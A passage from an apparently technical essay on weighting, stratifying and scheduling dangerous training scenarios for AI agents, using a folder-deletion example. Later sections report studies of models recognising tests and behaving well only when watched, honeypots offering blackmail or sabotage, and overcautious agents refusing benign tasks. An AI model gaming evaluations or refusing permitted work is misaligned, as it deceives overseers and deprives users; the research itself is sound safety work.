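*Per-decision weights* also shorten the product, without adding bias. A reward at step 50 depends only on what has happened up to that step, so its weight needs only the first 50 ratios, which keep an effective sample size of about 67%. But this requires a simulator that scores individual steps, and it does not help if the only penalty arrives at the end of a long episode.

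A learned value function can replace the product with one ratio per step, as in Frank and colleagues' method. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accelerated Policy Evaluation with Adaptive Importance Sampling*, using a small grid where lava occasionally blocks the way. Their method estimated the chance of a rare event from an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for ordinary simulation, and its results varied less between runs. Its episodes were longer, so the fairer comparison is 8,884 simulated steps against 78,300. The value function introduces bias because any error in its prediction for the next state feeds into the estimate for the current one.

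*Self-normalised weights* are weights divided by their batch average, so they always average 1. The resulting estimate is slightly biased because the same random episodes appear in the numerator and the denominator. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but self-normalisation can still increase the error for rare events. In Hesterberg's example, which estimates a 1% tail probability from 40 samples, self-normalised weights did worse than ordinary sampling. The mean squared error, in squared percentage points, was 2.5 for ordinary sampling, 0.07 for plain importance weights and 4.1 for self-normalised ones.

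The effect is milder in the folder example, where it raises the relative error of the dangerous share from 0.09 to 0.11. It can badly distort a batch of long episodes. If the batch has no episodes with zero or one backup failure, their share of the weight goes to episodes with two or three. Normalising within a group of attempts at the same scenario is worse, because it sets every weight to 1 and removes the correction.

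*Clipping* limits each weight to a maximum. If the developer caps weights at 10 in the 1,000-step example, the average weight drops from 1 to about 0.11, and episodes with three or more failures receive about 75% of the total weight, although they make up 8% of deployment. Clipping therefore brings back part of the distortion that the weights were supposed to remove, and the agent would learn to expect a backup system much worse than the real one. A cap of 10 would change nothing in the folder example, where no weight exceeds 1.25, but the lower limit that CeSoR uses would make live data look far too common.

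*Defensive mixtures* avoid this bias. The developer draws a share λ of episodes from the deployment distribution and the rest from a distribution that favours danger, then calculates every weight from the combined distribution:

$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(x)}{\lambda P_{\text{dep}}(x)+(1-\lambda)P_{\text{danger}}(x)}\le\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

No weight can exceed 1/λ, so the effective sample size is at least λN on average. The folder mix is already a defensive mixture, with about 80% natural episodes and 20% that always contain live data, so its largest weight is 1.25. Hesterberg generally used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

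In the backup example, running half of the episodes at the natural failure rate caps the weights at 2 and keeps the effective sample size at 50% or more, however long the episodes are. To calculate the weights, the program has to compute each episode's probability under both failure rates, including the one it didn't use. Mixing the two rates keeps the estimate usable, but it doesn't make the oversampled half of the data useful. An episode with ten failures gets a weight of about two millionths, because deployment almost never produces one. A smaller increase in the failure rate would give the agent more useful practice.

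### Policy ratios in language-model training

In language-model training, the exact correction for an outdated policy, or for small differences between the generating and training software, is the product of the probability ratios of all the tokens in a response. If each ratio had a second moment of only 1.0001, a batch of 12,000-token responses would have an effective sample size of about 30% of its actual size. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose method reuses old episodes, describes this drop in effective sample size as exponential in the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two policies are.

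The ratio for a single token can also have high variance. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks a token uses, which changes the token's probability. In one trained model, the part of the ratio that accounts for most of the variance averaged 0.16, but its square averaged 22.9. Their bound on the error of the exact correction was more than twenty times the corresponding bound with no correction.

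#### Token-level and sequence-level ratios

Most programs give each token its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios together. This adds bias, because a token's ratio does not account for how likely the preceding text was. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio at a fixed value, and masked versions such as IcePop drop tokens whose ratio falls outside a range. Yu, Zhao and colleagues propose a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident in a token. Their method had the best average score on mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested. Raising small ratios to a minimum reduced accuracy, which is consistent with the argument against a lower limit on scenario weights.

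Sequence-level methods use one ratio for the whole response. The product of all the token ratios corrects the bias but has high variance, and according to *Beyond Precision* (2026), capping or masking it sometimes only delays a collapse in training. GSPO uses their geometric mean instead. *SLIM-RL* (2026) adopts a similar ratio, citing GSPO's argument that noise from token-level ratios can build up with response length. The geometric mean is stable because it corrects very little. For a 1,000-token response whose true ratio is 8, it is about 1.002.

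Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that the effective sample size fell before training collapsed on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Capping the full product at 8 delayed the collapse longer than the other caps and masks they tried, but did not prevent it. They added a learning rate that shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size, and a baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. In a task with up to five tool calls per episode, training on episodes up to two updates old collapsed with the cap alone. The full method reached 27.8% on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam in 169 GPU-hours, while training only on fresh episodes reached 26.7% in 420 GPU-hours.

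Other methods use the effective sample size to adjust the ratios themselves. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) caps each token's ratio at the batch's effective sample size divided by its number of tokens. With episodes generated at low numerical precision, standard GRPO fell below the untrained model on all five benchmarks by iteration 30, while this method stayed above it. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) raises the weights to the largest power between 0 and 1 that meets a target effective sample size.

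#### Whether the correction is needed

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the importance ratio from GRPO's gradient but kept the rule that stops updates once the ratio leaves a set range. With two updates per batch, training on an arithmetic puzzle stayed stable. When they kept the ratio and removed the rule, training became unstable. The ratio's main benefit in this setting seems to be limiting how far the policy moves.

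The results differ with older data. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on episodes generated with its initial parameters. Test accuracy was 0.2% without a correction and 20.9% with capped token ratios, compared with 46.5% for training on fresh episodes. With the larger Qwen3-1.7B, capped ratios kept training close to the fresh-episode result until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below one half. Their remedy is to update the model that generates the episodes when this happens.

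Neither result justifies dropping scenario weights. Zhang and colleagues' ratios were close to 1, so removing them changed little, but the folder weights differ by a factor of 250 from the first update.

### Combining scenario weights, policy ratios and optimisers

A program that uses both corrections multiplies the scenario weight by the policy ratio. If the two are independent, their second moments also multiply. If the policy ratios have an effective sample size of 50% and the folder weights have one of 80%, the combined figure would be 40%. This figure is again misleading, because part of the drop comes from a scenario mix that makes the update steadier. Developers who use the effective sample size to set the learning rate or decide when to refresh the generating model should therefore compute it from the policy ratios alone.

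Like GRPO's limits, any cap should apply only to the policy ratio. A cap of 2 on the product of the policy ratio and the scenario weight would limit the policy ratio to 1.6 in safe episodes and 400 in dangerous ones. Tempering the product would also distort the scenario weights. For example, taking the square root of the folder weights would raise the effective share of live data from 0.1% to about 1.6%. Checking becomes worthwhile at 0.5%, so the agent would go back to checking every old folder.

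Adaptive optimisers such as Adam complicate this further. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the root of its average squared gradient, so it takes larger steps when the gradient is steadier. If we ignore the noise between attempts, a batch with 16 old folders and 32 attempts at each has an average gradient about 0.45 times its root-mean-square size in the natural mix and 0.96 times in the weighted enriched mix. Adam would therefore move roughly twice as fast in the same average direction with the weighted enriched mix, and a developer comparing the two could mistake the faster movement for a change in the objective.

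Adam can also cancel a scenario weight for parameters that matter only in dangerous episodes. A weight of 0.005 shrinks both the parameter's gradient and the root-mean-square gradient that Adam divides it by, so the step stays the same. This could restore some of the learning speed that weights remove in clear cases, such as live folders with a production label. Where safe and dangerous episodes update the same parameters, as with old unlabelled folders, the relative weights still determine the direction of the update.

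## Dividing scenarios into strata and choosing how many of each to train on

There are too many possible scenarios for a developer to set a separate probability for each one. Instead, the developer sorts them into strata, such as "old folders that hold live data". The developer has to decide where to draw the lines between strata and what share of the training episodes each one gets.

### What makes a useful stratum

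Strata are useful when the scenarios within each one are alike and differ from those in the others. For agents, the most important differences are the harm, whether anyone can undo it, whether the user has authorised the action, and how visible the danger is.

A deleted folder, a leaked password and a mistaken payment require different precautions, so training on one may not help much with the others. Episodes with greater harm also carry larger penalties, which add more noise to the update, so the developer needs more of these episodes to average it out.

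The right action can depend on whether it can be undone. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the agent can delete them first and restore them later. A folder with a complete backup therefore belongs with the safe scenarios, even if it looks exactly like one without a backup.

The same command can be right or wrong depending on whether it is authorised. A user's request is enough to authorise an agent to wipe that user's own test folder, but not a colleague's folder on a shared drive.

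Developers need to correct for oversampling more carefully when the agent can't see the danger, because making a danger more common in training can change the best action only if the danger is hidden. If a stratum mixes visible and hidden dangers, it is hard to tell where accurate importance weights matter.

As with importance weights, the developer should define strata by how a scenario starts and not by what the agent goes on to do.

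Too many strata are also a problem. Three levels for each of the four properties would give 81 strata. A run of 20 batches of 512 episodes, with 32 attempts at each scenario, contains only 320 distinct scenarios, or about four per stratum. The developer would also have to estimate 81 deployment shares. It makes sense to merge strata with similar stakes and the same right action.

A simple scheme has three strata: ordinary scenarios, dangerous ones, and ones that look dangerous but are safe, such as a folder named "production" that holds only test data. According to *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agent-SafetyBench similarly combines harmful tasks, benign tasks, and tasks that an agent can complete either safely or unsafely, so that the agent cannot rely on surface cues.

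### Matched pairs

If all the dangerous training scenarios involve databases and all the safe ones involve spreadsheets, an agent can earn the best possible reward by checking whenever it sees a database, without learning what makes a deletion harmful.

Matched pairs prevent this. The two scenarios in a pair are identical except for the fact that makes the action dangerous. For example, two folders could have the same name, size and date, and come with the same request, but one folder's access log shows that a nightly job still reads it, while the other's log ends three years ago. Each feature the folders share is equally common among dangerous and safe scenarios, so its likelihood ratio L is 1 and it cannot help the agent tell them apart. The agent has to read the log to do well on both.

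Pairing can teach the agent to ignore a useful clue, because some shared features are informative in deployment. In the folder example, a production label has an L of 500 in deployment, but its L in training is 1 if both folders in every pair carry it. The developer can avoid this by also training on unpaired folders in which the label is as informative as in deployment.

### AgentBoundary

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, extended the pair to a family of four tasks. They varied how risky a task sounds separately from whether the action is permitted. In one family, every task concerns a $50,000 invoice from the same vendor and the same budget log:

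| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds routine | *Easy-benign*: add a mock invoice to a test copy of the log | *Covert-malicious*: "adjust" the invoice for an audit and upload the log to the company's financial system |
| Sounds risky | *Hard-benign*: "inject" a "fabricated" invoice into a log that stays in a sandbox | *Harmful-source*: falsify the invoice and upload the log to mislead auditors |

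A language model builds each family in five steps:

1. It takes a harmful task and, if necessary, strengthens it until it ends in a concrete harmful action.
2. It writes the closest safe version by removing or authorising the harmful step.
3. It disguises the harmful task as routine work but keeps the steps that do the harm.
4. It rewrites the safe task in alarming language without changing what the agent has to do.
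5. It checks the four tasks against one another and sends any that fail back for revision.

The tasks are executable. Each family has a starting state, a set of tools, criteria for success and a list of forbidden outcomes. A language model simulates the tools' responses, and automatic judges examine the agent's actions and the final state. The agent receives only the request, the state and the tools.

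Human annotators reviewed 2,787 families, and 98% of their checks on the contrast between hard-benign and covert-malicious tasks passed. Yang and colleagues then tested 17 agents on 1,000 families. GPT-5.5 acted safely in 99.5% of covert-malicious tasks but completed only 28.7% of hard-benign ones. Kimi K3 was equally safe and completed 58.7%, so that level of safety does not require such a low completion rate. A version of Qwen3.8-27B without its usual refusals acted safely in only 66.4% of covert-malicious tasks but completed 90.2% of hard-benign ones. For 16 of the 17 agents, the most common failure within a family was to handle the covert-malicious task safely but fail the hard-benign one. Yang and colleagues concluded that current safety training mostly sets a general level of caution.

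The low completion rates probably overstate how cautious these agents would be in ordinary work. One hard-benign task asks the agent to "penetrate" a school bulletin system to praise a student, and few users write like that. The completion scores are also noisy. When two people rated the helpfulness of the same attempt on a four-point scale, they gave the same score only 49.6% of the time. Comparisons between agents are more reliable because they all faced the same tasks.

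The training experiment is more relevant to designing a training mix. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to revise an agent's reasoning before each action, using a separate set of four-way families. Across ten agents, the trained reviser raised hard-benign completion by an average of 18.2 percentage points and covert-malicious safety by 5.4 points. Part of the gain came from adding a revision step at all. With GPT-5.5, an untrained reviser raised completion from 28.7% to 46.7% but lowered safety from 99.5% to 87.6%. The trained reviser raised completion to 57.8% and kept safety at 99.5%.

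This suggests that matched families can teach a model to tell cases apart as well as to be cautious. However, the experiment used supervised examples rather than reinforcement learning, and it tested the reviser on families with the same design as its training families.

AgentBoundary's mix of tasks is also a design choice. Half of its tasks are harmful and about half of its families concern cybercrime, proportions far from what most agents encounter. A developer training on such a set would still have to decide how many episodes of each kind to run and how to weight them.

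### Neyman's allocation formula

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a solution to this problem for surveys in 1934. For each stratum h, let W_h be its share of deployment, n_h the number of training episodes, and S_h the spread of the gradient, meaning how far a typical episode's gradient lies from the stratum's average. The program averages the gradient within each stratum and adds up the averages, weighted by W_h. The variance of the result is

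$$\text{Var}=\sum_h\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h}$$

One more episode in stratum h reduces this by about W_h²S_h²/n_h². As with the variance-minimising mix for randomly drawn scenarios, the optimum is where that reduction is the same everywhere, which gives Neyman's formula for a total of n episodes:

$$n_h=n\,\frac{W_hS_h}{\sum_j W_jS_j}$$

Here the developer fixes the number of episodes per stratum, so those numbers no longer vary by chance, and only the spread within each stratum contributes to the variance of the estimate.

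Suppose ordinary scenarios have a spread of 1, alarming but safe ones 5, and dangerous ones 200:

| Stratum | Deployment share (W) | Spread (S) | W × S | Training share | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 | 1 | 0.989 | 80% | 1.24 |
| Alarming but safe | 0.010 | 5 | 0.050 | 4% | 0.25 |
| Dangerous | 0.001 | 200 | 0.200 | 16% | 0.0062 |

The variance is 1.5/n with these shares, 3.1/n with equal shares and 41/n with deployment shares, so most of the benefit comes from having a substantial number of dangerous episodes rather than from the exact split. As before, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can remove this benefit.

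#### Unequal costs

Some episodes take more computing time than others. If an episode in stratum h costs c_h, the developer should equalise the reduction in variance per unit of cost, which gives

$$n_h\;\propto\;\frac{W_hS_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

Suppose each dangerous episode takes four times as much computing as any other episode because the simulator has to restore many files after every attempt. The best shares are then about 87% ordinary, 4% alarming but safe, and 9% dangerous. Dangerous episodes become less common but still use 28% of the computing.

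If the agent practises on a scenario many times, the cost of writing it does not belong in c_h, but that cost still limits how many distinct scenarios a developer can afford.

#### Estimating the spreads

The developer has to estimate the spreads, but the estimates can be rough. The shares in the table would give a variance only 10% above the minimum if the dangerous stratum's true spread were 400 instead of 200, and 4% above the minimum if it were 100.

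*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) supports using rough estimates of spread in a related problem, measuring a model's accuracy from a limited number of test questions. Sampling equal or proportional shares from each stratum reduced the squared error to about 91% of its value under simple random sampling. Neyman's formula, with spreads estimated from a smaller model, reduced it to about 84%, close to the result with the true spreads.

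Researchers have used the same principle to decide how many attempts a model should make at each training problem. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) derives the formula for equally weighted prompts. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to problems grouped by difficulty, without increasing the average number of attempts. Across three model sizes, the share of mathematics problems solved within eight attempts was 9 to 11% higher than with standard GRPO.

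The spread also depends on the agent's current behavior, so it has to be re-estimated as the agent trains. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts the current model's success rate on each prompt before dividing up the attempts. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which covers sampling in general, draws a plausible value for each unknown spread and takes the next sample where it would reduce the variance most.

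Each stratum should keep a minimum share of the training scenarios, even if the formula assigns it less. Once an agent checks every dangerous folder, all its attempts in those scenarios earn −1 and the measured spread falls to almost zero. The formula would then remove dangerous scenarios from training, and the developer might not notice if the agent later stopped checking.

### Why alarming but safe scenarios deserve more

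Neyman's formula gives alarming but safe scenarios only 4% of training because they add little noise to the update. That is the right share for estimating the average gradient, but these scenarios also teach the agent which alarming features it can ignore.

In the run with 320 distinct scenarios, the formula gives about 255 ordinary scenarios, 52 dangerous ones and 13 that are alarming but safe. Suppose a virus scanner has recently modified files in one in ten of the alarming but safe folders. There is a 25% chance that none of the 13 scenarios includes such a folder, and in that case the agent may learn that an alarming folder with recent changes always holds live data. With 51 alarming but safe scenarios, the chance is only 0.5%.

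If the developer raises the share of alarming but safe scenarios from 4% to 16% and reduces the ordinary share to 68%, the variance of the update rises by only 11%. The change also provides one alarming but safe scenario for each dangerous one, as matched pairs require.

The change matters even more if the developer does not use importance weights. In deployment, one in 11 alarming scenarios is dangerous. If mistakes are as harmful as in the folder example, the agent should delete an alarming folder only if it finds evidence at least 20 times more probable for junk than for live data. In an unweighted mix with Neyman's shares, four in five alarming scenarios are dangerous, so the evidence would have to be about 800 times more probable for junk. Equal numbers of dangerous and harmless alarming scenarios reduce this distortion, but the evidence would still have to be 199 times more probable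 for junk.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a similar conflict between estimating an average and making a decision. When a developer labels a sample of prompts to decide on a model update, Neyman's allocation can undersample the prompts that matter most for the decision.

### When the scenarios inside a stratum are unrepresentative

Correct shares and weights ensure only that each stratum counts for the right amount in total. If all the dangerous scenarios involve database tables, but users mostly lose photos and documents, the agent practises on the wrong dangers. Running more episodes does not reduce the resulting error in the update, which is W_h times the difference between the average gradient in the developer's scenarios and in real ones.

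Having too few scenarios in a batch causes a related problem. With Neyman's shares, a batch of 512 episodes has about 83 dangerous episodes and 21 alarming but safe ones. If each scenario is attempted 32 times, those episodes cover only two or three dangerous scenarios and, on average, less than one alarming but safe scenario. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared one attempt at each of many prompts with eight attempts at each of an eighth as many prompts, keeping the total number of attempts the same. The gradient varied more with fewer prompts, especially when the training data was diverse.

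Using fewer attempts per scenario leaves room for a wider variety of scenarios. But with GRPO, a smaller group of attempts is more likely to contain only identical actions, from which the agent learns nothing. A developer can compromise by using moderately sized groups and rotating scenarios between batches.

#### Artificial-looking danger

Scenarios that look artificial can make an agent less careful in real use. Suppose 90% of the dangerous folders in training contain placeholder text the developer left in by accident, while only 5% of the safe ones do. The absence of placeholder text is then evidence of safety, with a dangerous-to-safe likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.95, or about 0.1.

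Suppose a real folder has other evidence of live data, with an L of 20. At the deployment base rate, the chance of live data is about 2%, so the agent should check. But real folders don't contain placeholder text, so an agent that has learned this false clue puts the chance at about 0.2% and deletes the folder. The same agent would look careful throughout training, even with correct importance weights.

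Matched pairs help if the same process writes both scenarios, because placeholder text is then equally common in each. They are not enough if the ordinary scenarios outside the pairs come from records of real use. Placeholder text would then mark a scenario as part of a pair, where half the scenarios are dangerous, and its absence would still suggest safety. The developer should build some of the ordinary scenarios with the same process, or add dangers to copies of real work sessions.

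### Agents that recognise tests

Besides noticing placeholder text, a capable model may infer that the whole situation is a test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how this kind of reasoning develops in OpenAI's models. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond what the scenario describes.

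One stage of training for OpenAI's o3 was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment scenarios. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Removing artificial safety scenarios from training would therefore not be enough to prevent test awareness.

Later alignment training had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned better reasons for behaving well, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about tests. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

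Schoen and Nitishinskaya worry that a model could behave well only when it believes someone is watching. In real use, they confirmed explicit metagaming in only about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. If an agent checks folders only when it suspects a test, it may rarely check them for real users.

Anthropic has found signs that models have similar awareness without expressing it. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In a related version of the model, awareness of being graded was concentrated in certain coding environments, became more common during training, and was less active in deployment. Suppressing it mainly changed the style and presentation of the model's work and did not noticeably increase serious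 misbehaviour. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. A gap in caution between training and deployment is therefore plausible, but there is little evidence yet that it is large.

### Training close to the test or far from it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on scenarios that closely resemble the failure a developer wants to prevent with training on quite different material. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 on honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model an opportunity to do something seriously wrong. In these, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

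Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar honeypots reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. New responses were then generated with added instructions to reason carefully about ethics, and those instructions were removed before training. Training on these responses, which more often explained why the bad option was wrong, reduced the rate to about 3%. Increasing the training data from about 30 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

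A much smaller dataset had 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Although the model did not use tools or face the dilemma itself, this dataset matched the improvement from the large honeypot dataset and gave better results on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of distance from the test, because Kutasov and colleagues also wrote the responses in the two datasets differently. For the advice dataset, a model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered more than the type of scenario. These experiments concerned deliberate wrongdoing, and most used supervised training, so their results may not carry over to accidental deletions.

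Variety also helped in a reinforcement-learning experiment. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to ordinary chat scenarios without changing the users' requests. Performance on the honeypots improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task. Varying the tools and setting may be an easy way for a developer with a limited number of dangerous scenarios to make each one more useful.

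Training close to the test also makes the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those it had trained on. Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 on any honeypot-like prompts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, an early version mentioned less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, but the rate rose to a similar level during training. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about why users make certain requests also led it to consider that a request might be a test.

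The developer should reserve some kinds of danger for testing the folder agent. Holding back a few folders from each stratum would show whether the agent had memorised individual scenarios, but those folders would still share the style of the training set. A better test would use a type of harm absent from training, such as overwriting a shared document, in scenarios that another team had written.

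## Reweighting scenarios by the agent's current failure rate

Neyman's formula gives the best shares for the agent at one point in training. As the agent improves, different scenarios become useful, so many developers use an adaptive curriculum, a rule that recalculates the training mix from the agent's recent results. This keeps practice useful but makes the apparent frequency of danger depend on how well the agent is doing.

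### Signals for choosing scenarios

Let f be the failure rate, the share of recent attempts at a scenario or stratum that failed. The simplest curriculum samples in proportion to f. It wastes attempts on scenarios no agent could pass, such as one with a broken tool, because their failure rate stays at 100%.

Sampling in proportion to f(1 − f) avoids this. The product is the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, so it is largest at a failure rate of 50% and zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds. *VCRL* (2025) selects prompts by this variance. *ARISE* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses f²(1 − f), which peaks at a failure rate of two thirds and so favours harder tasks.

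Some curricula use the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the critic's prediction and the sum of the next reward and the critic's new prediction. Others use regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a scenario and the reward the agent earned. In the folder example, deleting live data has a regret of 199 and checking junk has a regret of 1. A scenario that no agent could pass has zero regret.

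### Prioritized experience replay

Many of these methods descend from one for learning from stored experience. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, trained agents on Atari games from a memory of a million past steps. Earlier agents drew from this memory uniformly. Schaul and colleagues drew step i with a probability that grows with its TD error δ, and corrected for this with a weight:

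$$P(i)=\frac{(|\delta_i|+\epsilon)^{\alpha}}{\sum_j(|\delta_j|+\epsilon)^{\alpha}}\qquad\qquad w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

N is the number of stored steps, and the small constant ε gives every step some chance of replay. When α = 0, sampling is uniform, and when β = 1, the weights fully cancel the prioritization. In this version, β started at 0.4 and rose steadily to 1 by the end of training. Schaul and colleagues suspected that a small bias does little harm early on, when the policy is changing anyway, and that unbiased updates matter most near the end.

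Prioritization raised the median score on 49 games from 48% to 106% of human level. It raised the median from 111% to 128% when added to a stronger agent on 57 games, and made learning about twice as fast.

The folder example shows the effect of raising β during training. Suppose the memory contains only deletions of old folders, one in 1,000 of which held live data, and the program, unlike the Atari agents, does not clip rewards and errors. The critic cannot predict which folders hold live data, so each one produces a large error. With α = 0.6 and β = 1, live folders make up about 6% of replays once the critic has settled, but the weights return their influence to 0.1%. At β = 0.4, their effective share settles at about 0.6%, just above the 0.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile. An agent could therefore learn to check old folders early in training and unlearn this as β rises.

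The example also shows a weakness of TD error as a signal. Practice never shrinks the error on a live folder, because the error comes from missing information. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that TD error is a poor guide when rewards are noisy or some outcomes are unlearnable. They tried prioritizing by the change in error instead, but this did no better in preliminary tests.

Prioritization can find rare cases even when nobody has identified them in advance. In a side experiment, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training images for five of the ten handwritten digits. Sampling high-error images more often, with no correction, came close to the test accuracy of a network whose designers had given those digits 100 times the weight. Leaving out the correction was appropriate there because all ten digits were equally common in the test.

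### Prioritized Level Replay and regret

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, applied the idea to whole scenarios instead of stored steps, with the agent playing each scenario again under its current policy. The method ranks game levels by the average size of the critic's errors on the last visit. It then draws the next level from a mixture of two distributions, one favouring high-ranked levels and the other levels the agent has not visited for a long time.

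At the settings used for the main results, the top-ranked level receives about 99.9% of the draws that depend on rank. Replay still reaches other levels because each visit changes a level's score, and a tenth of replays depend only on how long ago a level was last visited. On 16 games with 200 training levels each, agents scored 28% higher on unseen levels than with uniform sampling. The gains appeared only when the program used both the rank-based and the time-based distributions.

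Prioritized Level Replay has no importance weights, so it trains the agent for whatever mix of levels its scores produce. A later version estimates regret and trains only on replayed levels. Jiang and colleagues explain that, at equilibrium, this version's policy minimises the largest regret over all scenarios.

Minimizing the worst-case regret ignores the base rate. An agent that checks a share c of old folders has an average regret of 199(1 − c) when the data is live and c when it is junk. The larger of these is smallest when the two are equal, at c = 99.5%, whether live data appears in one folder in ten or one in a million. If one folder in a thousand holds live data (p = 0.001), this agent would lose about 1 per folder in deployment, compared with 0.2 for an agent that always deletes. A correction called SAMPLR addressed this problem in a fruit-choice task.

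### Curricula for language-model agents

ARISE trains a tool-using agent on 1,728 tasks grouped by type. Another model judges which behaviours, such as verifying results, the agent still gets wrong in each type. The sampler then favours types where the agent is only partly reliable. The full method raised Qwen3.5-27B's pass rate on SkillsBench, a benchmark of expert workflows, from 23.4% to 45.6%. Much of that gain came from other parts of the method, but removing the sampler lowered the score, and a sampler based on task outcomes alone recovered only part of the loss.

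*UI-Mate* (2026) describes a more conservative design for training an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Part of each batch follows the task collection's proportions, and the rest comes from applications where the agent's success rate is well below average. If the collection's proportions matched those in deployment, this would be a defensive mixture.

Some developers create new scenarios from failures instead of choosing among existing ones. *From Failure to Mastery* (2026) tested two models on 2,095 tools and built hard training samples around the tools that both used incorrectly. *SENTINEL* (2026) generates new tasks aimed at an agent's weaknesses when it no longer learns from the existing ones. If a developer adds dangerous scenarios this way, their share of training rises both because there are more of them and because their high failure rate gives them more weight.

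Other curricula remove scenarios. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops coding tasks that its agent always solves or repeatedly fails. Before training starts, a method called POLARIS removes every prompt that the model solves in all eight attempts, according to *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026). This filter is a poor test of safety, because an agent that deletes live data in 5% of attempts would still pass all eight 66% of the time, and the scenario would then be removed.

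### Groups that teach nothing

The mix of useful scenarios also changes when the developer has chosen no curriculum at all. GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with different rewards. For pass-or-fail rewards and G attempts, the probability of such a group is

$$1-f^G-(1-f)^G$$

With eight attempts, a group is usable about 8% of the time if the agent fails 1% of attempts, and about 94% of the time if it fails 30%. As the agent masters a type of scenario, that type therefore appears in fewer updates. In the training logs analysed in *EP-GRPO* (2026), 53.6% of steps produced groups with no signal early in a mathematics run, and 61.8% did late in the run.

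The usual remedy is dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (2025). The program generates attempts for more prompts than it needs, discards groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and continues until the batch is full. When *DAPO* added this as the last of several changes, Qwen2.5-32B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 42% to 50%. *WEFT* (2026) and *UI-Mate* also exclude groups with equal rewards when training agents. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling did not reliably improve performance and added considerable computation.

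The computation matters most when failures are rare. If a program samples one scenario until it has at least one success and one failure, the expected number of attempts is 1/f + 1/(1 − f) − 1, where f is the failure rate. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a 10% success rate, which takes about ten attempts. A 10% failure rate takes the same number, and a 1% failure rate takes about 100.

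Dynamic sampling need not change the agent's training objective. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves that filtering out groups with no signal only rescales the average update. Those groups contributed zero to the update, so replacing them increases the weight of every other group by the same factor.

The proof assumes that replacements come from the whole training mix. If the developer instead guarantees each stratum a fixed number of usable groups, the program must generate more groups in strata where the agent rarely fails, and those strata have too much influence on the update. With groups of eight, about 34% of groups are usable at a failure rate of 5% and 57% at a rate of 10%. Equal quotas would therefore give a stratum with a 5% failure rate about 1.7 times its intended influence relative to one with a 10% rate.

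### How the danger prior drifts

Sampling by failure rate does change the training objective, and the change grows or shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of dangerous and ordinary scenarios, and the agent fails 10% of the ordinary ones. If it fails 60% of the dangerous ones, sampling by f makes the dangerous share

$$q=\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.1}\approx 86\%$$

Once dangerous failures fall to 5%, q falls to 33%. With a base rate of 0.001, the enrichment factor k drops from about 6,000 to 500. Other rules drift too:

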